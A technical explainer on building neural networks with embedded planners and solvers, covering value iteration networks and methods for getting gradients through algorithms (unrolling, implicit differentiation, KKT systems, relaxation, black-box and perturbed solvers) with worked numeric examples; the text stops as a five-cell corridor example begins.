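# Differentiable algorithms inside neural networks: building, testing and inspecting learned planners and controllers

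## What an embedded algorithm is and why people build one

An embedded algorithm is an explicit procedure, such as a route planner or a solver for an optimization problem, that runs as one part of a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples or by trial and error. Designers usually leave the whole computation to training, but with an embedded algorithm they write one step themselves, in a form that lets training signals pass through it, and training adjusts the parts around it. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and control engineering (the steering of vehicles and other machines) have built such networks since the mid-2010s, mostly for tasks in which the right action now depends on a goal many steps away.

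Robot navigation is the usual example. In *Integrating Algorithmic Planning and Deep Learning for Partially Observable Navigation*, Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2018) placed a simulated robot in a building that had not appeared in its training. The robot had a camera and a floor plan that showed the walls and the goal but not the robot's starting position. In the hardest version of the task, the plan also left out the furniture.

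A policy is any rule for choosing actions. One way to steer the robot is with a reactive policy, a network that maps observations to actions with no explicit planning step. Training stores responses that worked in the training buildings in the network's weights. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) found in *Value Iteration Networks* that standard reactive networks easily learn to solve their training maps but do poorly on new ones. For example, suppose the robot is in a room whose only door is on the west side, and the goal is just behind the east wall. The robot must start by moving away from the goal, and if a builder moves the door, the correct first step changes too.

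The alternative is a network that reads the map, runs the same planning procedure in every building, and acts on the result. It might give every cell of the map a number, high for walls and low for open floor, then find the route with the lowest total and take the first step. When the door moves, the numbers change and so does the route, with no retraining.

### Decisions, rewards and training

Planning research usually describes such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that the action leads to state $s'$. The word "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of future rewards, with each further step of delay shrinking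 a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

An optimal policy attains the highest possible value from every state. *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses a navigation task much like the one above, with 1,444 states (a 19×19 grid with four headings), a reward of 20 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and −0.1 for any other action, and $\gamma = 0.99$. With these settings, a state ten moves from the goal by the shortest clear route has an optimal value of about 17.4, and a state thirty moves away about 12.4. Once a planner has computed the values, the robot can reach the goal by moving towards higher ones. One way to compute them is value iteration, a planning algorithm that repeatedly updates each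 state's value from the values of the states reachable from it.

Training needs a source of correction. In imitation learning, the network trains on observations paired with an expert's actions and learns to reproduce those actions. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and collects rewards without being shown the right action, and training makes the more rewarding behaviour more likely. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare this to the children's game of "hot or cold".

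Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how bad the network's output was. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing the slopes. It starts at the loss and works back through the network's operations, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule.

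### Encoder, algorithm and reader

Networks with an embedded algorithm share a common layout. An encoder $e$ turns the observation $o$ into the algorithm inputs $z$, the quantities on which the algorithm runs. The algorithm $A$ computes a result $y$, such as a route or a table of values, and a reader $r$ turns the result into an action:

$$z = e(o), \qquad y = A(z), \qquad a = r(y, o)$$

For a weight $\theta$ in the encoder, the chain rule gives

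$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

where $L$ is the loss. Neural networks supply most of these factors as a matter of course. The exception is $\partial y/\partial z$, the change in the algorithm's result when its inputs change slightly, which an off-the-shelf planner does not report. When the designer can supply it, or a workable substitute, an error in the final action can correct the encoder. This is end-to-end training: adjusting all parts of a system together from the error in its final output.

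The policy in *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) is such a chain. Its encoder takes two successive frames of a game with moving obstacles and predicts a start, a goal, and a cost for every grid cell at every future time step. A shortest-path solver finds the lowest-cost route, and the reader looks up the action that makes the first move along it. The whole chain runs again at the next time step. The training data contain only an expert's trajectories, not the correct cell costs. Training adjusts the encoder when the solver's route differs from the expert's.

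The parts vary widely in size. In a value iteration network, the encoder produces a map of rewards, and the reader is a small network that receives only the planner's values near the robot's current position. Karkus, Hsu and Lee needed a larger reader because their planner uses a floor map that does not show furniture. Their reader also takes in the camera image and can depart from the plan to get round a chair, so it is in effect a reactive policy working under a planner. The encoder can also be almost absent. Differentiable model predictive control optimizes a short future trajectory, applies the first step and solves again, and its cost and dynamics can be learned numbers that do not depend on the observation.

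The algorithm lacks different information in different fields. For robotics, *Differentiable optimization for robotics* (Amos, 2024) lists dynamics, costs, goals, constraints and landmarks as things that may have to be learned.

### Learning a procedure and building one in

Shortly before this layout became popular, researchers built networks that learn a procedure from examples. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network to a bank of memory. They made each read and write "blurry", spread over all the memory locations in varying degrees, so that the whole machine was differentiable. Trained only on examples of copying sequences of one to twenty random vectors, the machine could also copy far longer ones, with a few errors at length 120. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a standard design for sequences, failed soon after length 20. From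 the memory locations the machine used, the researchers wrote its apparent method in a few lines of pseudocode: store each vector in the next location, return to the start, and read the vectors back in order.

A companion task showed that a learned procedure can be incomplete. The machine was trained to copy a sequence a stated number of times, up to ten. It could produce more than ten copies, but it lost count and emitted the end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh.

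The differentiable neural computer followed in 2016 with better memory management, including links that record the order in which it wrote to memory. According to *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), it learned to find shortest paths in randomly generated graphs and then applied the skill to transport networks, including the London Underground. Science News, in *AI system learns like a human, stores info like a computer* (2016), compared it with a GPS app, which can plan the same journey because people programmed it to.

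Value iteration networks, which Tamar and colleagues presented at NIPS that same year, are closer to the GPS app. The designers build in the planning procedure, and training finds the rewards and transitions for it to work on. Machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a good definition of the field in his note on *Value Iteration Networks*. He places it in a family of papers in which researchers rewrite a known algorithm so that gradients can pass through it, build it into a bigger network, and train the whole network end-to-end. He adds that a deep or recurrent reactive network also has some capacity to learn planning-like computation, though far less explicitly.

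Both lines of work continue. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) follows work on learned procedures from neural Turing machines to graph networks that imitate the intermediate states of classical algorithms. In work on built-in algorithms, *ZipMPC* (2025) trains a controller that plans a short way ahead to imitate one that plans much further ahead. The vocabulary has also spread to self-driving cars. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls a driving system end-to-end even when it has distinct parts, as long as the planning objective shapes or couples them.

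### Three promises

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual complaints that reactive policies are uninterpretable, generalize poorly, and need a lot of data. Advocates promise that embedded algorithms will need less training data, generalize better to new or larger problems, and have internal quantities that a person can read.

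An embedded algorithm is meant to reduce the training data needed, because it supplies the planning computation that a reactive network would have to learn along with the task. Tamar and colleagues concede that a rich enough reactive network, trained on data covering every configuration, could in principle match an optimal policy everywhere, but they argue that this would take more data. Vlastelica and colleagues claim a larger advantage, a reduction of "orders of magnitude" compared with naive learners. The size of any reduction must depend on how well the algorithm suits the task, and Karkus, Ma and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen built-in assumption speeds up learning at first but may limit performance later.

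A network may generalize to new problems of the size it trained on, or to problems larger than any it has seen, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Karkus, Hsu and Lee tested the first kind, using new buildings of the same size. After training in 10,000 random environments, their network reached the goal in 97.5% of trials across 200 unseen environments when furniture only blocked the camera's view. When furniture missing from the floor plan also blocked the robot's way, the success rate was 91.5%, or 83.0% counting only runs without a collision. These are good results for a hard task, but the paper does not compare the network with any other trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the planner.

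Being able to read what the network has learned is the most attractive of the promised benefits, but also the least certain. Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that one can take the learned cost and dynamics out of the controller and analyse them on their own, whereas a reactive policy has no such components. Learned components sometimes look right, as in the reward map that Tamar and colleagues extracted from a trained network, which was strongly negative at obstacles and strongly positive at the goal.

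A small example from Karkus, Ma and colleagues shows that a planner trained end-to-end can succeed with an inaccurate model. A robot on a tiny grid must get from cell A to an apple in cell G without stepping in a puddle, and the dry route, through B, C, F, I and H, takes six moves. Value iteration with a horizon of only four steps could not find a way round the puddles, even with a perfectly accurate model of the grid. When the researchers trained the model end-to-end, the planner found the dry route, but the model now predicted that a single move right from A lands in C, two cells away. Anyone can print and read the learned transition table, but it describes the grid incorrectly.

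Training rewarded good routes, and a false model gave better routes than a true one, so learning the false model was not a malfunction. Vlastelica and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that their network need not learn the exact costs, since only the optimal trajectory matters. Karpathy had asked whether the rewards and dynamics learned by the 2016 networks were the "correct" ones. He also asked whether the part of the network that received the planner's output used it at all, given that training could set the weights on it to zero. End-to-end training can make up for a weak algorithm because it is free to adjust the internal quantities, but the same freedom means that a quantity may not represent what its name suggests.

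### Whether to embed an algorithm at all

A builder first has to settle whether a suitable algorithm is known. Folding clothes, an example from Karkus, Ma and colleagues, offers little to build on because nobody has a good description of the states a shirt can be in. As a rule of thumb, Karkus, Hsu and Lee expect a built-in algorithm to matter most when a task calls for complicated behaviour that a planner can derive from a fairly modest model. By the same rule, a reactive policy can do well when a task needs a complicated model to describe but has a simple solution.

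If the builder already has the inputs a planner needs, such as the street map in a GPS app, an ordinary planner will do the job without any learning. Tamar and colleagues make this point about their own maze experiment, where exact value iteration could have computed the optimal policy directly.

Unknown inputs do not make end-to-end training necessary, because it may be possible to learn them separately. Karpathy calls this the more standard approach, but says that fitting a model of the environment and then planning on it does not work well in practice. One of the paper's experiments suggests otherwise, at least for perception. The task was to plan routes across Mars from overhead photographs, with steep ground counted as an obstacle. The value iteration network, which was trained without obstacle labels, succeeded in 84.8% of cases. An ordinary planner reached 90.3% using the output of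 a classifier trained on true obstacle labels from elevation data. Where good labels exist, learning the inputs separately is a serious option and may be the better one.

The case for learning from the final task is strongest when such labels are missing, or when the algorithm is so approximate that correct inputs give poor results, as on the puddle grid. Karkus, Hsu and Lee found something similar at full scale. When furniture only blocked the view, a planner using the true model and the same approximate algorithm reached the goal in 81.1% of trials, well short of the trained network. But that planner was also the expert the network learned from, and the researchers had trained the network only on the planner's successful runs. When they included the failures, the network did no better than the planner.

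The algorithm may also be needed only during training. *Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations* (2021) defines "algorithmic supervision" as applying an algorithm to a model's predictions and supervising the algorithm's output. For instance, a network can learn to predict three-dimensional shapes by having a renderer draw each predicted shape and comparing the drawing with a silhouette. After training, the network can predict shapes without the renderer.

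Embedding an algorithm can also make a network harder to design and train. The designer of a value iteration network has to specify which states connect to which, and Karpathy wondered how much of a problem that would be outside simple grids. Repeated computation makes a network deep and hard to train. Many algorithms also contain operations with no useful derivative, such as looking up an entry in a table, drawing a random sample or picking the best of several options. Each of these needs a smooth replacement or some other source of gradients before the encoder can learn from the final error.

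## How to get gradients through an algorithm

The missing factor $\partial y/\partial z$ is the sensitivity of an algorithm's result to its inputs. Researchers obtain it, or a usable substitute, in four ways. Unrolling differentiates every step the algorithm took. Implicit differentiation differentiates the equations that the final solution satisfies. Relaxation replaces abrupt operations, such as picking the largest number in a list, with smooth ones. Black-box methods leave a discrete solver unchanged and rerun it on altered inputs.

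We can compare unrolling with implicit differentiation on a problem with one variable. Suppose the algorithm finds the $x$ that minimizes $x^2 - px$, where the network supplies $p$. The slope of this function is $2x - p$, so the minimum is at $x = p/2$, though most algorithms have no such formula for their answer. For $p = 4$ the answer is 2, and a small increase in $p$ raises it by half as much, so the correct derivative is 0.5.

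### Unrolling

Suppose the algorithm finds the minimum by gradient descent. It starts at $x = 0$ and at each step moves against the slope by 0.25 times its size:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.25\,(2x_k - p) = 0.5\,x_k + 0.25\,p$$

With $p = 4$ the iterates are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they tend to 2. Each iterate is a smooth function of $p$ and the previous iterate, so the chain rule applies one step at a time. For any update rule $x_{k+1} = T(x_k, p)$,

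$$\frac{dx_{k+1}}{dp} = \frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx_k}{dp} + \frac{\partial T}{\partial p}$$

The term with $\partial T/\partial x$ carries forward the effect of $p$ on earlier steps, and $\partial T/\partial p$ adds its direct effect on the current step. In the example, $\partial T/\partial x = 0.5$ and $\partial T/\partial p = 0.25$. The starting point does not depend on $p$, so the derivative of $x$ with respect to $p$ starts at 0, then increases to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, approaching 0.5.

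Automatic differentiation software does this bookkeeping, but only for algorithms written in that software. In *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021) point out that this usually means reimplementing the solver, and that not every algorithm is suitable. They add that backpropagation uses memory in proportion to the number of steps, because it starts from the last step and needs the intermediate values of all of them. Running the recursion forwards avoids this storage, but its running time grows with the number of variables. A compromise is to store only some steps and recompute the rest when needed. The solver library described in *Optimistix* (2024) offers a scheme of this kind, called online treeverse.

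The derivative's error can grow before it shrinks, even while the solution improves steadily. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) named this effect and showed that, for quadratic problems, fast convergence in the long run always comes with this early growth in error.

The example above does not have this problem, but a small change produces it. Suppose the algorithm minimizes $px^2/2 - x$ with $p = 1$. The solution is $1/p = 1$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-1/p^2 = -1$. Gradient descent from $x = 9$ with step size 0.5 gives the iterates 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. The unrolled derivatives are −4.5, −4.75, −3.88, −2.94 and −2.22. The derivative's error rises from 1 at the start to 3.75 after two steps, and is still 1.22 after five, when $x$ is only 0.25 from the solution.

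Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, explain the growth with a bound that also covers problems that are not quadratic. Let $e_0$ be the initial error in the solution and $g_k$ the error in the derivative after $k$ steps. If every step shrinks the distance to the solution at least by a factor $\rho < 1$, then

$$g_k \le \rho^{k-1}\left(\rho\, g_0 + k\, e_0\, \Gamma\right)$$

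where $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the derivatives of the update rule depend on $x$. The factor $k$ allows the error to rise before $\rho^{k-1}$ brings it down. In the original example $\partial T/\partial x$ and $\partial T/\partial p$ are constants, so $\Gamma = 0$ and the error simply halves at each step. In the modified problem $\partial T/\partial p = -0.5x$, and a bad early $x$ contaminates the derivative.

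Mehmood and colleagues analyse a remedy called truncation, which leaves the early steps out of the derivative. In the modified problem, treating $x_3 = 2$ as a fixed number and differentiating only steps four and five gives −1.25 instead of −2.22. Truncation also saves memory and computing time. Differentiating a step backwards takes about three to four times as much computation as running it, so in one of their examples, the computation needed to run and differentiate 500 steps would also be enough to run 800 steps and differentiate only the last 400. Starting the solver from its solution to the previous, similar problem has much the same effect, because it skips most of the bad early steps.

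Whether the growth matters depends on when the network stops iterating. The value −2.22 is a poor estimate of the exact solution's derivative with respect to $p$, but it is the exact derivative of the fifth iterate. If the network always stops after five steps, its loss depends on the fifth iterate, so unrolling gives the right gradient.

### Implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation needs only the finished solution. At the minimum of $x^2 - px$ the slope is zero, so $2x - p = 0$. When $p$ changes, $x$ must change so that the equation still holds. Differentiating the equation with respect to $p$ gives $2\,dx/dp - 1 = 0$, so $dx/dp = 0.5$, whatever starting point or step size the solver used.

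In general the solution $x^\star$ satisfies some set of equations $F(x^\star, p) = 0$. The implicit function theorem says that if $F$ is smooth and the matrix $\partial F/\partial x$ is invertible at the solution, then $x^\star$ has a derivative with respect to $p$, and it solves the linear system

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx^\star}{dp} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial p}$$

$F$ can be the slope of the function to minimize, as here, or the change made by one more step of the algorithm, $T(x, p) - x$, which is zero at the solution. For the gradient descent above, the second choice gives $dx^\star/dp = 0.25/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. This equals the series $0.25\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots)$, whose partial sums are the unrolled derivatives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) states the general result that unrolling amounts to cutting short the Neumann series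 for the inverse matrix in the implicit gradient. The paper uses implicit differentiation in two of its case studies and unrolling in a third.

Because the gradient is computed without going back through the solver's steps, memory does not grow with the number of steps, and any existing solver can be used. In the software by Blondel and colleagues, the user writes the conditions $F$ in a few lines of Python, and the library differentiates them and solves the linear system. It solves the system using only matrix-vector products, so it never has to form the whole matrix. On one task, learning a tiny set of artificial training images, implicit differentiation ran four times as fast as unrolling with the same solver. *Optimistix* also uses implicit differentiation by default.

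Real solvers stop slightly short of the exact solution. Blondel and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the error in the implicit derivative is at most proportional to the error in the solution. They also find that after $t$ steps of gradient descent, on problems with enough curvature, the implicit derivative's error is smaller than that of unrolling by a factor of about $t$. In the modified problem, the condition is $px - 1 = 0$, so the implicit formula gives $-x/p$. At the fifth iterate, 1.25, this equals −1.25. The error is 0.25, about a fifth of the 1.22 left by unrolling.

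The guarantee applies only near a solution. In a controller that plans with a learned model, the solver may run out of time or have no fixed point to reach. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* warns that implicit differentiation usually gives wrong gradients in these cases, and suggests unrolling as a reasonable alternative.

### Constraints and the KKT conditions

Planners and controllers often have to respect hard limits, such as a maximum motor force. At a limit the slope of the objective need not be zero, so the condition $2x - p = 0$ no longer describes the solution. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, derived the gradient for quadratic programs, which minimize a quadratic function under linear constraints:

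$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b,\ \ Gz \le h$$

Earlier layers of the network can supply any of $Q$, $q$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$. The solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which give every constraint a multiplier, a number measuring how hard the constraint pushes on the solution. With multipliers $\nu$ for the equalities and $\lambda \ge 0$ for the inequalities, the conditions that matter for the derivative are

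$$\begin{aligned} Qz^\star + q + A^\top \nu^\star + G^\top \lambda^\star &= 0 \\ Az^\star - b &= 0 \\ D(\lambda^\star)(Gz^\star - h) &= 0 \end{aligned}$$

where $D(\cdot)$ turns a vector into a diagonal matrix. The last line means that each inequality either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero.

Amos and Kolter then let every quantity change by a small amount and require the conditions to go on holding. This gives one linear system for the changes in the solution and the multipliers:

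$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & G^\top & A^\top \\ D(\lambda^\star)G & D(Gz^\star - h) & 0 \\ A & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} dz \\ d\lambda \\ d\nu \end{bmatrix} = - \begin{bmatrix} dQ\,z^\star + dq + dG^\top \lambda^\star + dA^\top \nu^\star \\ D(\lambda^\star)(dG\,z^\star - dh) \\ dA\,z^\star - db \end{bmatrix}$$

Training needs only the gradient of the loss $\ell$, so there is no need to compute the effect of every input on every part of the solution. It is enough to solve one system with the transpose of the same matrix, putting the loss gradient on the right-hand side:

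$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & G^\top D(\lambda^\star) & A^\top \\ G & D(Gz^\star - h) & 0 \\ A & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} d_z \\ d_\lambda \\ d_\nu \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} (\partial \ell/\partial z^\star)^\top \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The gradients are then short expressions, for example $-d_z$ for $q$, $d_\nu$ for $b$, $D(\lambda^\star)d_\lambda$ for $h$ and $-\tfrac12(d_z z^{\star\top} + z^\star d_z^\top)$ for $Q$.

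Now add the bound $x \le 1.5$ to the running example. The unconstrained answer for $p = 4$ was 2, so the solution moves to the bound. The conditions are $2x - p + \lambda = 0$ and $\lambda(x - 1.5) = 0$, which give $x = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. For small changes they become

$$2\,dx - dp + d\lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda\,dx + (x - 1.5)\,d\lambda = 0$$

Since $\lambda = 1$ and $x - 1.5 = 0$, the second equation reduces to $dx = 0$, so the derivative of $x$ with respect to $p$ drops from 0.5 to zero. Increasing $p$ raises $\lambda$ but leaves $x$ at the bound. Unrolling gives the same result if the algorithm clips every step to the bound. The third step would have landed on 1.75, but clipping returns it to 1.5, and the derivative is zero from then on.

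The zero derivative is correct, but it can stall training. If the right answer were 1, an encoder that supplied $p = 4$ would get a zero gradient from this example. The bound would still get a nonzero gradient, because raising it slightly raises $x$ by the same amount. In differentiable MPC, a control at its limit also has a derivative of zero.

At $p = 3$ the solution is exactly at the bound and would be there even without the constraint, so $\lambda$ and $x - 1.5$ are both zero. The second equation then becomes $0 = 0$, and the matrix has no inverse. The derivative does not exist there, because the slope is 0.5 on one side and 0 on the other. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) uses a least-squares solution in this case. For the two equations above, the smallest such solution gives 0.4, which is usable even though it isn't a derivative.

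Agrawal and colleagues made the method much easier to use. Earlier layers required users to rewrite each problem by hand in a fixed standard form. Their software accepts convex problems written in close to ordinary mathematical notation, provided they follow certain composition rules, and converts them to a standard form called a cone program. It then calls a solver and converts the answer back. The conversions are affine maps (linear apart from a constant), so differentiating them takes little compute, and the implicit function theorem gives the derivative of the solver.

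For large problems, the linear system takes the most computation. Factorizing the KKT matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size, while solving the system afterwards takes time proportional to the square. Amos and Kolter's solver already factorizes almost the same matrix while solving the problem and reuses the result, so computing the gradient takes little extra time. This does not help when the matrix is too big to build, so *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) approximates the gradient for convex problems using only first derivatives, without forming or inverting a KKT matrix.

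*lapanda* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2026) extends the matrix-free approach to nonconvex problems with general constraints. Its solver replaces the constraints with penalties and multiplier terms, solves a sequence of easier problems, and differentiates only the last one. On a test problem with 1,000 variables, the backward pass took 37 milliseconds and the solver used 5.3 MB of memory. A version that built the KKT matrix explicitly needed 218 milliseconds and 80 MB, and the widely used CasADi software needed 2,325 milliseconds and 250 MB. With 100 variables, however, CasADi's backward pass was slightly faster than *lapanda*'s. These are the developers' own benchmarks. The method also trades some accuracy for speed, because the finite penalty leaves an error in the gradient, which the developers held below 2% in this comparison.

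They also report a case outside the standard theory. A mobile robot had to avoid a rectangular obstacle, and the way they wrote this constraint made the KKT matrix singular. The established solver acados failed to converge in the configurations they tried. With their own solver, the robot completed the task and learned from it, although their convergence proof does not cover such problems either.

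### Relaxation

The methods so far assume that the result changes smoothly with the inputs. Now suppose that a planner chooses between route A, with cost 3, and route B, with cost 4. It picks A and returns (1, 0). Suppose the loss gradient with respect to this choice is (1, −1). Using less of A and more of B would then reduce the loss, so training should raise A's cost and lower B's.

Suppose a solver chooses the lower-cost of two options. If the costs differ, a small enough change in either one leaves the choice the same, so the derivative is zero. If the costs are equal, the choice jumps and there is no derivative. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the gradient of such a solver exists almost everywhere, but the problem is that it is always zero.

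A relaxation returns a blend of the routes. The usual smooth stand-in for "pick the cheapest" gives each route a share that falls exponentially with its cost:

$$\text{share of A} = \frac{e^{-3s}}{e^{-3s} + e^{-4s}}$$

The steepness $s$ sets how close the blend comes to a firm choice. With $s = 1$, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the chain rule gives a gradient of (−0.39, 0.39) on the two costs. Training moves against the gradient, so it correctly raises the cost of A and lowers the cost of B. With $s = 10$, the share of A is 0.99995, almost the exact answer, but the gradient shrinks to about (−0.0009, 0.0009).

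Petersen, Borgelt and Deussen (2019), in *AlgoNet*, apply the idea to whole programs. An if-statement normally runs one of two branches. Their version computes both and adds them together, weighted by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\text{result} = \sigma(c)\cdot\text{then} + (1 - \sigma(c))\cdot\text{else}, \qquad \sigma(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-sc}}$$

Here $c$ is the quantity the condition tests, and it is positive when the condition holds. Gradient descent can now change $c$, so training can move the program from one branch to the other. If gradients passed only through the branch that ran, $c$ would have a gradient of zero.

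For loops, Petersen and colleagues keep a weight $r$ that stands for the probability that the program is still inside the loop. It starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by a smooth function of the loop condition. An instruction to add 1 to a variable adds $r$ instead, and copying $x_1$ into $x_0$ becomes

$$x_0 := r\,x_1 + (1 - r)\,x_0$$

The recipe works on a Turing-complete language, so in principle it can smooth any computable algorithm. Applied to a program that multiplies whole numbers by repeated addition, it produces a smooth version that also interpolates between whole numbers. According to the paper, though, smoothing by hand with knowledge of the problem works better than this automatic translation.

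The SoftSort layer handles sorting in a similar way. It follows bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring elements that are in the wrong order, but makes each swap partial. At a very high steepness, it behaves like ordinary sorting and provides no useful gradients. At a moderate steepness, each pass also mixes the values a little, so after infinitely many passes they would all equal their average.

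Relaxation uses at least as much memory as unrolling, because training still backpropagates through every step, and the program has to compute branches that the original program would have skipped. A smooth loop may never finish, since $r$ shrinks without reaching zero, so the programmer has to set a cut-off.

The main drawback is that the relaxed program gives a different answer from the original. For example, it can return a mix of 73% of one route and 27% of another, which a robot cannot follow. Vlastelica and colleagues also object that a relaxed algorithm gives up the speed and guarantees of the best existing solvers, which engineers have spent decades improving.

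### Gradients for black-box discrete solvers

Vlastelica and colleagues keep the original solver and change only the backward pass. Their method applies to any solver that receives a list of costs $w$ and returns the discrete choice $y$ with the lowest total cost $w \cdot y$, such as a shortest-path algorithm. After the solver has returned $y(w)$, the backward pass takes the loss gradient $dL/dy$ and does three things:

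1. It shifts the costs to $w' = w + \lambda\,\frac{dL}{dy}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the designer sets.
2. It runs the solver again on $w'$ to get a second choice, $y_\lambda$.
3. It returns the scaled difference between the two choices as the gradient on the costs:

$$\nabla_w = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\,y(w) - y_\lambda\,\right]$$

In the example, $w = (3, 4)$ and $dL/dy = (1, -1)$, so the shifted costs are $(3 + \lambda,\ 4 - \lambda)$. Route A remains cheaper as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5. The solver then returns the same choice twice, and the gradient is zero. With $\lambda = 2$ the shifted costs are (5, 2) and the solver picks B. The gradient is

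$$-\tfrac12\,[(1, 0) - (0, 1)] = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$$

and training raises the cost of A and lowers that of B.

The formula is the exact gradient of a smoothed loss. The true loss has a step where the gap between the costs of B and A is zero, because the planner switches routes there. The method replaces the step with a ramp, which in this example runs from a gap of 0 to $2\lambda$. The gap here is 1, so it lies on the ramp only if $\lambda$ is more than 0.5. A larger $\lambda$ makes the ramp longer, so more inputs receive a gradient, but the ramp is less steep and approximates the true loss less closely. With $\lambda = 10$, the gradient would be only (−0.1, 0.1).

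Vlastelica and colleagues suggest choosing a $\lambda$ that makes the shift roughly as large as the costs, and they found that the exact value did not matter much. Their experiments used values of about 10 to 20. Each gradient takes one extra call to the solver and requires storing only the costs and the first choice. The method covers only linear objectives, and it provides gradients for the costs but not for the rules that determine which choices are allowed. Part of the theory also fails if the solver is only approximate.

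Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, get a gradient by adding random noise to the costs. A single noisy run still gives a discrete choice, but the average choice over many runs changes smoothly with the costs. If $d$ is the noise and $\varepsilon$ its strength, the average choice is

$$y_\varepsilon(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y(w + \varepsilon d)\,\right]$$

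For noise with a density proportional to $e^{-\nu(d)}$, where $\nu$ is smooth, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y_\varepsilon}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y(w + \varepsilon d)\,\nabla\nu(d)^\top\right]$$

*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) omits the factor $1/\varepsilon$ from this formula, so its version is correct only when $\varepsilon = 1$. The formula uses only the solver's outputs, so computing it does not require differentiating through the solver.

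With standard normal noise on each route and $\varepsilon = 1$, the planner picks A in about 76% of runs, and the gradient on the costs is about (−0.44, 0.44). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it almost never picks B, and the gradient is nearly zero. In practice, the designer estimates the average by sampling. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) describes drawing a number of perturbations and solving the problem for each. A hundred samples require a hundred solver calls, and with few samples the gradient is noisy. The black-box formula with $\lambda$ needs only one extra call, but it may return exactly zero. The derivative of the noisy average is nonzero for every pair of costs in this example, though it can be very small.

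### Choosing a route

Implicit differentiation is usually better than unrolling when the result changes smoothly with the inputs and the solver reliably converges. Matrix-free versions have extended it to larger problems. Unrolling suits short, fixed runs and solvers that stop before converging. For discrete choices, the best method depends mainly on whether the rest of the network can work with a blend of the options.

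| Route | Type of algorithm | Number of iterations | Exact constraints | Cost of one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Smooth steps, written in differentiable code | Few, or a fixed number that may stop short of the solution | Only if the steps enforce them, for example by clipping | Memory grows with the number of steps |
| Implicit differentiation | Continuous problem with known solution conditions | Any number, if the solver converges | Yes, to the solver's tolerance | One linear system, and no stored steps |
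| Relaxation | Program with branches, loops, sorting or a maximum | Few, since blurring and memory both build up | Usually not, because the output is a blend | Like unrolling, plus the branches that the original would skip |
| Black-box formula with $\lambda$ | Discrete solver with a linear objective | Any number, since the solver's steps do not matter | Yes, but the gradient cannot adjust them | One extra solver call |
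| Perturbed optimizer | Discrete solver | Any number, if each call is fast | Yes in each run, but not in the average | One solver call per sample |

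## Building a grid planner from value iteration

The value iteration network (VIN) of 2016 gets its gradients by unrolling. Tamar and colleagues noticed that one update of value iteration on a grid uses only operations that image-recognition networks already perform, so they could assemble a planner from standard parts. An update first works out $Q(s,a)$, the worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$, from the current values. It then gives each state the worth of its best action:

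$$Q_k(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_k(s'), \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a Q_k(s,a)$$

### Five cells and a goal

Suppose a robot can move left or right in a corridor of five cells. The goal is cell 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and no other cell gives a reward. The task ends at the goal, so we hold its value at 1 from the first update on. All other values start at zero.

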